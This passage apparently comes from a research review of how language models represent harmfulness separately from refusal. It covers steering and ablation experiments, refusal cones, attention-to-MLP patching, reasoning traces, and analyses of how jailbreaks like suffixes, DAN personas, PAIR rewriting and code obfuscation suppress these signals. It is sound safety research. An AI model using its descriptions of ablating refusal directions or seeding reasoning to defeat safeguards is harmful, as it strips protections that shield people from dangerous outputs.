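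Reblitz-Richardson also reran a version of the reply inversion task. Adding the harm direction changed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B, which is twice the size of the Qwen model that Zhao and colleagues tested. In Llama-3.1-8B it at first changed 23%, but after he matched the lengths of the vectors and added a random direction as a control, it changed none and shifted the model slightly towards the "safe" answer.

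Zhao and colleagues report no random-direction control for this task, and they found the expected pattern on Llama 3, the predecessor of the model on which the rerun failed. The evidence that the harmfulness direction changes a model's assessment of a request is therefore stronger for Qwen models than for Llama models. The rerun also provides little evidence about much larger models, since a 14-billion-parameter model is still small.

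### Steering with one category of harm

Zhao and colleagues also used the reply inversion task on Qwen2 to test whether differences between the harmfulness directions of various categories of harm affect the model's answers.

They took harmful requests from the hate, harassment and violence category, to which the unsteered model should answer "Certainly", and subtracted harmfulness directions computed from different categories. The more often the model switched to "No", the better the direction worked. They report the best layer for each direction:

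| Source of the harmfulness direction | Requests answered "No" |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence (same category) | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |

The averaged direction worked about half as well as the category's own. If the model had a single representation of harm, the two should have worked about equally well. The adult content direction worked as well as the matching category's, and the researchers suggest that Qwen2 may represent the two kinds of harm similarly.

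Like any difference of means, though, a category's direction may represent subject matter as well as harmfulness. Subtracting it might make the model treat the request as if it were about something else, which would also produce a "No".

Refusal directions for different categories may also differ more than one would expect from their high cosine similarities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steering along different refusal directions had nearly identical effects at high strength but distinguishable effects at moderate strength. Directions from safety and content-policy refusals raised the refusal rate steeply, while those from refusals over missing capability or vague requests raised it more gradually.

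*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B into components aligned with particular categories. Ablating the features aligned with one category mainly reduced refusals in that category. Refusal directions therefore differ across categories, though less than harmfulness directions do.

### Harm signals outside the shared direction

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tried to separate what harm categories share from what is specific to each. They studied Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same 11 CatQA categories as Zhao and colleagues.

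To reduce the effect of subject matter, the researchers wrote harmful and harmless prompts in pairs with a similar topic and sentence form. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis, and the harmless prompt asks for one to grow heirloom tomatoes. They kept a pair only if the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. This gave 100 pairs for each category and another 100 drawn from all the categories.

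They computed a harm vector from each set at the last instruction token. The pooled set gave a general harm vector $v_g$, and each category gave its own vector $v_c$. They then removed the general part from the category's vector:

$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g$$

where $\hat v_g$ is $v_g$ scaled to length one. They call the remainder $\tilde v_c$ the category residual. This is the same calculation as ablation, applied to a category's vector instead of an activation, so the residual is at right angles to the general harm vector.

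If the general vector captured everything about harm, adding a residual to a harmless request should not make the model call the request harmful. Park and colleagues tested this with the reply inversion task on 100 harmless Alpaca prompts, adding each residual to the tokens of the request. They measured how much steering increased the number of answers with "Certainly" near the start.

The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and the remaining five had little or none. The categories ranked in almost the same order in every model, with rank correlations of 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen (1 would mean an identical order).

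This suggests why the averaged direction did poorly in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. For hate and adult content in particular, some of what makes a model classify a request as harmful lies outside the direction that all the categories share. Several residuals had little effect, although all of them had the same length and were added to the same tokens, so adding a vector of that length is not enough by itself to change the answers.

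The pairs remove subject matter better in some categories than in others. In one adult-content pair, the harmful prompt asks for a pornographic screenplay and the harmless one asks for a romantic drama. The subject itself makes the first request objectionable, so no pairing could separate the subject from the harm. Adult content is also one of the two categories with the strongest residuals, which makes it harder to say that its residual represents harm beyond the topic.

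Park and colleagues next added the residuals to ordinary harmless prompts, this time at all tokens of the request and the closing template, and counted refusals. The residuals could cause refusals too, but the category rankings were less similar between models, with correlations of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.59 for the same three pairs of models. The adult-content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama.

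Within each model, residuals that made requests look more harmful also tended to cause more refusals, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.94. The exceptions are more telling for the question of separate signals:

| Residual added to Qwen2.5-7B | Increase in "Certainly" answers (harmful) | Harmless prompts newly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 percentage points | 1.0% |
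| Illegal activity | 5.1 percentage points | 7.1% |

Adding the hate residual made Qwen call most harmless requests harmful, but it refused almost none of them. The illegal-activity residual had a much smaller effect on its harm judgements but caused more refusals. The difference in refusals is small, at one versus seven out of about 100 prompts, while the difference in harm judgements is much larger. As in the original task, the steering tokens differed between the two measurements, and the refusal count relied on a short list of stock phrases. Steering Qwen also required a strength of 0.6 times the length of the general harm vector, compared with 0.25 for the other two models, so the effect sizes are not comparable between models.

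In their last experiment, they added a residual at one layer, at the last instruction token of a harmless prompt, and measured how closely the activations in later layers matched the general harm vectors for those layers. Most residuals increased the match more than random directions did, and the effect grew with steering strength. So a vector with no general harm component at one layer can lead the model to produce one in later layers. A second set of 100 prompts gave consistent results in all three experiments, though the three models are similar in size and the categories come from one taxonomy.

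### Orthogonal directions can still affect each other

Park and colleagues' last result raises a wider problem with using right angles as evidence that two signals are separate. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) had studied this problem for refusal in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*.

Suppose directions $r$ and $v$ have length one and are at right angles, so that $r^{\top}v = 0$. Ablating $v$ from an activation $x$ leaves its component along $r$ unchanged:

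$$r^{\top}(x - v\,v^{\top}x) = r^{\top}x$$

This holds only at the layer where the ablation happens. The next layer's attention and multi-layer perceptron read the altered activation and can turn a change along $v$ into a change along $r$. For example, suppose an activation is (3, 2), with the $r$ component first and the $v$ component second, and the next layer adds to the first number any amount by which the second exceeds 1. Without ablation, the first number becomes 4. With $v$ ablated, the second number is 0, so the layer adds nothing and the first number stays at 3. Ablating $v$ has therefore lowered the component along $r$ in the next layer, even though the two directions are at right angles.

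Wollschläger and colleagues found this in real models. They searched for refusal directions with gradient descent, which adjusts a vector step by step to improve a score. A direction scored well if adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones, with little change to its other answers. They forced one such direction to be at right angles to the usual difference-of-means refusal direction. They then ablated each in turn on 128 harmful requests and measured how strongly the last token's activations aligned with the other. Ablating either direction weakened alignment with the other in later layers.

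They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions are independent in this sense if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer. They added this condition to the search and found several refusal directions that were independent of one another and of the difference-of-means direction. Each worked far better as an attack than a random direction, though those found later worked less well than those found earlier. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating four or more of them together got more harmful answers than ablating the difference-of-means direction.

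They also looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. A refusal cone consists of all the directions that can be made by adding together a few basis vectors in non-negative amounts:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

They found cones with up to five basis vectors in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although directions sampled from the larger cones were less reliable. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, bigger models supported cones of higher dimension. The researchers acknowledge that the directions may not capture fully distinct mechanisms, because they optimised every direction towards the same target replies. They also acknowledge that they may have missed other refusal regions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) suggests there is more to find, because five-dimensional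 steering subspaces still did not capture part of refusal in general contexts on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

These results limit what we can conclude from the reply inversion task, because Zhao and colleagues tested only one of many refusal directions. Another direction in the same cone might change a model's assessment of harm as well as its refusals.

The low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions also doesn't show whether changing one would change the other. Zhao and colleagues did not test representational independence, which would involve ablating the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and measuring the refusal direction at the last template token, then doing the reverse. If a model refuses because it recognises harm, removing the harm signal should weaken the refusal signal, so the model should fail this test. Yeo and colleagues' experiment with sparse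 autoencoders supports this expectation.

"Separate" can therefore mean that the two directions are distinguishable and affect a model's answers differently, which the steering experiments support for several small models, but it can't mean that they are causally independent.

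## How a harmfulness signal is turned into a refusal inside the network

If models refuse because they recognise harm, something in the network must turn the harmfulness signal into a refusal. Yeo and colleagues found that weakening harm features also weakens refusal features, but they didn't identify which parts of the network connect the two. Later studies have traced the connection layer by layer and, in models that reason before they reply, token by token.

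### Attention updates and MLP updates

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and an instruct model, which is the base model after post-training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

At each layer, attention and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) each add a vector to an activation. The researchers call each of these vectors an update. For every update, they measured how much information it carries about harm and how strongly it pushes the model towards refusing.

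The researchers trained a probe on each update to the residual stream to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and recorded its AUROC. Because an update can repeat information the residual stream already holds, they also checked whether adding the update improved a probe on the residual stream itself.

To measure the push towards refusal, they took the step that turns the last layer's activation into next-token scores and applied it to activations from earlier layers. This shows which words an activation would favour if the network stopped there. They compared a set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens typical of refusals with a set $\mathcal{C}$ typical of compliance:

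$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

Here $z_w(h)$ is the score that activation $h$ gives to token $w$, and RES stands for refusal evidence score. An update's refusal writing score is the change in RES from adding the update. The researchers averaged this score over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones.

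Suppose an MLP raises the refusal evidence from 1 to 4 on harmful prompts and from −2 to −1 on harmless ones. Its writing scores are 3 and 1, so the difference is 2. If an MLP raised both by 3, the difference would be 0, because it would make the model equally more inclined to refuse harmful and harmless prompts.

Attention updates gave higher AUROCs than MLP updates in all 36 models when averaged over layers, and the gap was largest in the early layers. Early attention updates also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to tell apart in the residual stream, while MLP updates made almost no difference. In all 18 instruct models, however, MLP updates favoured refusal words on harmful prompts more strongly than attention updates did, mostly near the end of the network.

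The attention result follows partly from how these networks work. In instruct models, the researchers measured activations at the last marker before the reply. That marker is the same for every request, so any information about the request in its activation must have arrived through attention. An attention update therefore had to be the first to separate harmful from harmless prompts.

Nothing guarantees the MLP result in the same way, but late MLPs might push towards whatever words the model is about to use. To check, the researchers compared the push towards refusal words with the push towards 16 control sets of words. The push towards refusal words was 1.10 times as strong as the push towards control words in the base models and 4.20 times as strong in the instruct models. They also tried four lists of refusal and compliance words on three models, and MLP updates pushed harder than attention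 updates in 11 of the 12 combinations.

### What post-training changes

Post-training did not systematically raise the probes' AUROCs, so the base models already separated harmful from harmless prompts. But it increased the MLPs' total push towards refusal on harmful prompts in all 18 pairs, and attention's in only 12.

The push also moved towards the end of the network. The median share of positive MLP writing that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23.01% in the base models to 63.86% in the instruct models.

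This comparison mixes two changes, though. The researchers gave the instruct models their chat template and measured at the start of the reply, but measured the base models at the final token of the input. For six pairs, they repeated the experiment with identical plain text that ended in "Assistant response:" and measured both models at the final colon. The instruct models' MLPs still pushed harder towards refusal in all six pairs, but the late share rose in only two:

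| Model | Late share, base | Late share, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.41% | 22.60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.47% | 79.36% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.71% | 21.52% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49.52% | 43.16% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.29% | 60.81% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.34% | 15.32% |

Post-training strengthens the push towards refusal, but its concentration in late layers seems to depend on the chat template too. This fits Leong and colleagues' proposal that models rely heavily on the template tokens when deciding whether to refuse. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models refused less often when the researchers removed those tokens.

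### Cutting the path from attention to the MLPs

These measurements show where each signal appears, but not whether the MLPs use what attention supplies. To test this, Weng and colleagues used patching: they saved part of the computation from one prompt and inserted it while the model processed another. They paired each harmful prompt with a matching harmless one. For each model, they chose a group of attention layers that carried clear information about harm and a group of mostly later MLP layers that pushed towards refusal.

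First, they inserted the harmful prompt's attention updates into the run on the harmless prompt, at the last token before the reply, which should make the model more likely to refuse. They then repeated the patch but reset the chosen MLP updates to their values from the unpatched run. If the attention patch works through those MLPs, resetting them should remove its effect. For example, if the patch raises the refusal evidence from 2 to 12 and the reset lowers it to 5, the reset has removed 7 of the 10 added points, or 70% of the effect.

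The table shows results for three models without reasoning, each with 100 pairs. As a control, the researchers also reset the same number of MLP layers, picked at random from those after the attention patch.

| Model | Effect removed, chosen MLPs | Effect removed, random later MLPs | Harmless prompts refused: no patch | With patch | With patch and reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 49.3% | 11 | 24 | 14 |
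| Qwen3-8B | 65.4% | 30.4% | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82.3% | 73.5% | 14 | 58 | 16 |

The patch made all three models refuse more harmless prompts, and the reset brought refusals back close to their original level. In a separate check on 50 held-out pairs, resetting the MLPs removed 26.5% of the patch's effect in Llama, 79.4% in Qwen3 and 82.8% in Gemma. Resetting attention in the same layers removed 19.2% of the effect in Gemma but made it 15.4% stronger in Llama and 34.6% stronger in Qwen3, so the MLPs carry more of the effect than attention does in these layers.

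In Gemma, resetting randomly chosen MLPs removed nearly as much of the effect as resetting the selected ones, which suggests that the conversion is spread over many layers. The result doesn't hold in Qwen3.5-9B, where resetting the MLPs removed less than a fifth of the effect and the patch itself left the number of refused harmless prompts at 29.

Patching in the other direction, from harmless to harmful prompts, had a weaker effect on behaviour. Gemma answered 22 of 100 harmful prompts instead of 4, but Llama answered only 10 instead of 8. Replacing a few layers' attention updates at one token therefore caused some refusals but rarely removed them. By that point, the model probably has evidence of harm in other layers or at other tokens, which the patch doesn't change.

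### Shared recognition across languages

A model that refuses a harmful request in English will often comply when the same request is written in a language with less training data. This could happen because the model doesn't represent the request as harmful in the other language, or because it does but that representation doesn't trigger a refusal.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* studies refusal in Sarvam-30B, an open mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. In this model, the harm direction was nearly at right angles to the late change that accompanies refusal. The researchers computed a harm direction for each layer in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, using translations of the same paired prompts.

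At layer 11, in the middle of the 19-layer network, the harm directions for the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with each other and 0.90 with the English direction. The middle layers also held the least information about the prompt's language. A probe identified the language 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for random guessing.

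Sarvam-30B therefore represents harm in much the same way in all six languages, so most of the gap probably arises later. Weaker recognition of harm in the Indian languages could still explain part of it. The harm direction had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and a harm probe was about 7 percentage points more accurate in English.

The late layers handle harmful requests differently in each language. At each layer, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use correlated most with harm in each language. They then divided the number of experts on both the English list and an Indian language's list by the number on either list. This overlap averaged 0.43 at layer 11 but only 0.03 at layer 18, which is about what chance would give. The researchers suggest this may explain why refusals fail in some languages and not in others.

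They also estimated how much each component contributes to the score of a refusal word, by multiplying the component's output by how sensitive the score is to it. Nearly all of the net effect came from the last layer, where the experts (which replace the MLP in this type of model) contributed +9.5 and attention contributed −8.9. In Weng and colleagues' instruct models, attention also had a slight net effect against refusal.

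If attention holds refusal back in the last layer, weakening it should produce more refusals. Halving attention's output there made Sarvam-30B refuse 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, and only 1 of 35 benign ones. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 9%. When the output was cut to a quarter, the model refused only 37% of the harmful prompts and perplexity nearly doubled. Doubling the experts' output more than doubled perplexity and produced partly garbled replies.

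In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model, the same analysis found experts that push towards refusal and attention that pushes against it equally strongly. The model answered 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages, compared with 7% in English.

### Why one steering step is not enough

Adding the harm direction once, at layer 10 of Sarvam-30B, raised the log-probability of a refusal word by 1.70 at that layer. The gain had shrunk to 0.62 by layer 14, and at the output the refusal word was slightly less likely than without steering. This suggests that the late layers do not simply read the harm signal from the middle of the network.

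Adding the direction again for every token the model generated, by contrast, made Sarvam-30B refuse 65% of the harmful prompts in the Indian languages that it had answered before, but only 4% of the benign ones. A random direction of the same length produced refusals for about 13% of the harmful prompts. In a sweep over layers, steering produced refusals for 93% of the harmful prompts at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14.

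The researchers conclude that the model builds up its refusal over many tokens instead of computing it in one pass. But Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it replies, so steering may instead make it write about harm in its reasoning, and later tokens may respond to that text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. The researchers checked this behaviour only on Sarvam-30B, because they ran Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning.

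### What the refusal decision depends on

A refusal could draw on everything a model has learned about right and wrong, or on a much narrower signal. Reblitz-Richardson tried to determine which of these OLMo-3-7B uses. He wrote pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to embezzle from an employer and how to manage the employer's funds honestly.

He also built a moral subspace, a set of directions along which activations for morally loaded text differ most from those for similar neutral text. It can include just the strongest direction or as many as 16.

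The test is an interchange: the researcher swaps content between the two requests in a pair and measures how the activation at the start of the reply changes. It can move along the refusal direction, or along a judgement direction that separates approving from disapproving moral verdicts. If a swap limited to the moral subspace moves the activation as far as a swap of everything, then the subspace holds all the information that matters for that decision. Reblitz-Richardson calculated

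$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change when the swap covers only the top } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{change when the swap covers everything}}$$

separately for refusal and for judgement. For example, in the first 23 pairs, swapping everything moved the activation by 0.0833 along the refusal direction. A swap limited to a single harm direction, computed at the last instruction token as in Zhao and colleagues' work, moved it by 0.0261. The ratio is about 0.31. A swap along three random directions moved it by only 0.0005.

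With 42 pairs in total, the results for the moral subspace were:

| Moral directions swapped | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Judgement uses more of the subspace as the subspace grows, while refusal levels off after three directions. Over all 42 pairs, the harm direction alone gave 0.33, so the larger moral subspaces added nothing to refusal beyond that one direction. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and not on the model's wider moral knowledge.

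The evidence that refusal and judgement depend on the moral subspace to different degrees is suggestive but not firm. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero, and settling the question would take an estimated 140 pairs. The 19 pairs added to the original 23 were also inconclusive on their own.

If the harm direction accounts for a third of the effect on refusal, something else in the requests accounts for the other two thirds. That could include other kinds of harm, since Park and colleagues found harm signals outside the general harm direction, or differences in topic between the paired requests.

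The test also measures movement along an internal direction rather than actual refusals. On a separate set of requests graded by severity, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most harmful ones.

One result in the same paper suggests that judgement does affect refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgement direction at one layer, OLMo-3 refused 74 of 100 harmful requests, up from 62. Removing random directions changed no refusals. He leaves open whether the judgement direction contributes to the refusal decision or only lies close to it.

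He also measured which components move the activation along the refusal direction. MLPs contributed 38%, less than attention. The attention contribution came from many heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, and 67 heads were needed to reach 80% of their combined effect.

This seems to contradict Weng and colleagues' finding that MLPs dominate, but he measured movement along a direction halfway through the network, whereas they measured support for refusal words. Attention could carry the decision into the last template token by the middle layers, and later MLPs could then turn it into words.

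### The refusal direction before post-training

Weng and colleagues' results suggest that models learn to recognise harm during pretraining and learn how to respond to it largely during post-training. Researchers can examine this more closely in OLMo-3 because its developers released versions of the model from different stages of training.

Reblitz-Richardson treated the base model's difference between harmful and harmless requests as a possible precursor of the refusal direction. Its cosine with the instruct model's refusal direction was 0.155, above the chance range for random directions, so the two are weakly linked.

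The precursor doesn't seem to be developing into the refusal direction. Across 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, its cosine similarity with its own final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0, while its cosine similarity with the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

The moral subspace developed differently, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.999 with its final pretrained form by the end of pretraining. The first stage of post-training then rotated it by about 40 degrees, and the later stages left it there.

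These results support the view that post-training builds most of the refusal mechanism. But some of the low cosine similarity may arise because he read both directions at the template marker before the reply, and a base model has had little chance to learn what that marker means. Weng and colleagues' control with identical plain text shows how much such format differences can matter.

### Differences between models

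Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3 with three other models, but only OLMo-3 went through the full test with 42 pairs.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Interchange at layer 12 | Moral subspace gives 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement; harm direction alone gives 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Interchange with 19 pairs | Moral subspace gives 0.54 of the effect on refusal, harm direction alone 0.38; gap between refusal and judgement unresolved |
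| GPT-OSS-20B | Cosine similarity only | Refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace |

In Llama, refusal depends on moral content about as broadly as judgement does. That could explain why removing the refusal direction impaired moral judgement in Llama but not in OLMo-3 or Qwen. Qwen lies somewhere between Llama and OLMo-3. The GPT-OSS result is only a correlation.

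Some of the apparent difference between models may also depend on the layer where Reblitz-Richardson measured. When he ran the test on OLMo-3 at layer 12 to match Llama, the moral subspace gave 0.43 of the effect on refusal and 0.53 of the effect on judgement, a much smaller gap than he found at layer 16.

The decision to refuse also seems to form earlier in Llama than in OLMo-3. At layer 16, adding harmful content from the paired request moved Llama's activation towards refusal, but removing harmful content had no clear effect, although it did at layers 8 to 14. Weng and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in the same model, where their attention patch made it refuse harmless prompts but rarely made it answer harmful ones.

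GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model, behaved differently because it writes a reasoning trace before replying. When Reblitz-Richardson started the trace with an argument that the request was harmful, the model refused 7 out of 7 benign requests. When he started it with an argument that the request was legitimate, the model answered 6 out of 10 harmful requests that it had otherwise refused, and 5 out of 10 when he repeated the test. In such models, the step from recognising harm to refusing depends partly on text that the model has written itself.

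### How reasoning traces affect refusals

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured how much a reasoning trace determines whether the model refuses. They gave 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts to Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs). For each prompt, they generated five reasoning traces and five replies from each trace, and an automatic evaluator scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

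If the model had already decided before it began to reason, the reasoning trace would make little difference to its reply. Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every reply after the first scores 0 while every reply after the second scores 1. The standard deviation across all replies is 0.5, but within each trace it is 0. Holding the trace fixed reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003.

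They then chose prompts where the outcome depended strongly on the reasoning, and regenerated the rest of the reasoning from successively later sentences. In the DeepSeek model built on Llama, the first sentence often settled the outcome, whereas in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome was settled more gradually. For a request about identity theft, the Llama-based model nearly always complied if its reasoning began with the statement that it was trying to figure out how someone might do this, but refused in all 15 attempts if the reasoning began with the statement that someone was asking how to do it. The same two sentences had similar effects on the other DeepSeek model.

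Both opening sentences mention identity theft, so the model may well recognise the harm in both cases. But Yamaguchi and colleagues measured only refusal and compliance, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the opening sentence changes the model's assessment of the request or only its response. The selected prompts are also unusual, because many others led to the same outcome regardless of the trace.

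Removing the refusal direction made all four models answer more harmful prompts, but less reliably than it does in non-reasoning models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal in reasoning models therefore probably involves more than the single direction found in earlier chat models.

### The end of the reasoning trace

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusals from reasoning models' activations at the last token of each example. On harmful prompts, they then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

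In models that often comply with harmful requests, the probe's refusal score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which belong to the fixed template that closes the reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which are better at refusing, showed little or no drop. The researchers call the drop a refusal cliff. When they cut the reasoning short, the cliff shrank and refusals became more common.

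To find the cause, the researchers scored each attention head by how far its output alone moved the probe towards or away from refusal. A few heads pushed strongly against refusal. Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced the share of harmful replies to below 10%. On JailbreakBench, the two models they later retrained gave harmful replies to 32.0% and 31.2% of requests before any changes.

Yin and colleagues infer that the models recognise harm while reasoning and that these heads then suppress the refusal, but they never measured recognition separately. They trained the probe on harmful requests that a model refused and ordinary requests that it answered, so it could detect harm, refusal or both. The high score during reasoning might reflect a plan to refuse, or just the harmful subject of the text. The head experiment shows that some heads reduce refusals, but not what the earlier high score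 represents.

Weng and colleagues measured the harmfulness signal and the push towards refusal separately in six reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Probes could tell harmful from harmless prompts at every point sampled, although less accurately in the middle of the reasoning than at the start and end. The MLPs' push towards refusal words stayed weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 just before the reply. With reasoning switched off, it reached 13.94 at the same point.

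The patching experiment suggests that the models often decide whether to refuse before the end of their reasoning. In Qwen3-8B without reasoning, inserting a harmful prompt's attention updates just before the reply raised refusals of harmless prompts from 11 to 39 out of 100. With reasoning, the same kind of patch raised them only from 7 to 9. In Gemma-4-12B, refusals rose from 14 to 58 without reasoning, and from 8 to 9 with it. Once the model has written its reasoning, a change at the final token has little effect, probably because the text of the reasoning already points towards one reply. The measure may not show this earlier decision because it is based on words that open a refusal, and those words are unlikely to come next in the middle of a reasoning trace, whatever the model is going to do.

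## Jailbreaks: which of the two signals is suppressed

A jailbreak could stop the model from representing a request as harmful, or it could leave that representation in place and block the refusal that would normally follow. Researchers can check which happens by measuring the harmfulness and refusal signals separately.

Which signal a jailbreak suppresses depends on the attack and on where in the prompt researchers measure. Differences in where they measure account for much of the disagreement between studies.

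### Suffixes, templates and persuasion

Zhao and colleagues compared three kinds of jailbreak. Adversarial suffixes add optimised gibberish to a request, templates embed it in a ready-made prompt, and persuasion rewords it as an appeal to the model. The researchers gave each prompt a harmfulness score and a refusal score, and compared them with the scores of plain harmful requests that the model refused.

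Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score at the last template token below zero, so these prompts resembled requests that the model answers. But the harmfulness score at the last instruction token sometimes stayed high. Persuasion could turn the harmfulness score negative, as it is for harmless requests. When the researchers used the harmfulness score as a monitor, it was positive for 91% to 100% of successful suffix prompts, depending on the model, but for only 42% to 75% of persuasion prompts.

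Yu and colleagues had suggested that attacks make malicious requests look benign by erasing the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues' results show that an attack can suppress refusal without reversing the harmfulness signal. They also suggest a reason for the earlier finding. A jailbroken request may resemble a harmless one at the last template token only because the model is about to answer both.

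A negative harmfulness score after persuasion may mean that the model failed to detect the harm, or that the rewording removed some of it from the text. The label "harmful" was assigned to the original request, and a version that gives a respectable reason for asking is less plainly harmful, even if the reply is just as dangerous.

### The plane of harmfulness against refusal

Chua and colleagues studied three other attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR uses another model to reword the request, and CodeAttack disguises the request as code. They left out suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them.

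For each successful jailbreak, they measured how far the activation at the last instruction token extends along the harmfulness direction, and how far the activation at the last template token extends along the refusal direction. Each prompt then becomes a point on a plane. Plain harmful requests are high on both axes and harmless ones are low on both. At layer 27 of Llama, the attacks fall in different places:

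| Attack | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Signals in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing (DAN) | High | Low | Strong on both axes, like ordinary harmful replies |
| Semantic rewriting (PAIR) | Below zero | High | Strong on both axes, like ordinary harmful replies |
| Code obfuscation (CodeAttack) | Low | Low | Weaker on both axes, but distinct from harmless replies |

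The harmfulness results also hold at other layers. Persona prompts activated the harmfulness direction from layer 12 to layer 28. Activations along that direction were negative at nearly every layer for rewritten prompts and near zero throughout the network for code prompts.

These results agree with Zhao and colleagues' findings on harmfulness. The harmfulness signal tends to persist when an attack adds framing around a request and to weaken when an attack rewords it. With code obfuscation, the model's activations show almost no sign of harmfulness or an upcoming refusal.

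The contrast between persona framing and rewriting is less well established for Qwen than for Llama. In Qwen, code prompts again overlapped with harmless ones, but persona and rewritten prompts both had moderate to high values on both axes. The paper also reports that rewriting makes the harmfulness reading negative in both models, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's moderate to high values.

### Attacks that succeed while the refusal direction is active

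The PAIR result on Llama is puzzling. If the refusal direction triggers refusals, a prompt that scores highly on it should fail as a jailbreak, yet the plot includes only successful jailbreaks. The result also conflicts with the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt.

One possible explanation is that the direction represents more than refusal. Like other directions computed from AdvBench and ordinary requests, it also reflects differences in subject and style. A reworded request still concerns the same subject, so it could score highly on it even though the model is about to answer.

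A second possibility is that a prompt scores well above harmless requests on this axis but still below the level at which the model refuses. A third is that PAIR suppresses a different refusal direction, since Wollschläger and colleagues found several that control refusal.

Comparing successful and failed PAIR prompts would help test the idea of a threshold. Higher scores for the failed prompts would support it. If both groups scored the same, the direction would not be tracking the model's decisions on reworded requests.

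The last token itself may be a simpler cause of the negative harmfulness readings. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction at the last instruction token for 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the identity of that token explained the readings along the direction. A prompt's score could therefore depend on whether it ended in a full stop, a question mark or a word. But after the researchers centred the readings within each final token, what remained still agreed between identically trained models about as well as the refusal direction did.

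Chua and colleagues found the most negative readings for PAIR at layers 0 to 4 and 28 to 32. Rewriting a request often changes its final token, which is a plausible cause of the early readings because a model has processed little of a long request's meaning by then. The changed token is a less natural explanation for the late readings. Chua and colleagues instead suggest that the rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded text.

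The same problem affects suffixes, because the last token of the user's text is then part of the suffix. If the harmfulness score is still positive at that token, the signal persists even when the final token changes, which makes Zhao and colleagues' result for suffixes more convincing than their result for persuasion.

### Harm signals in the reply

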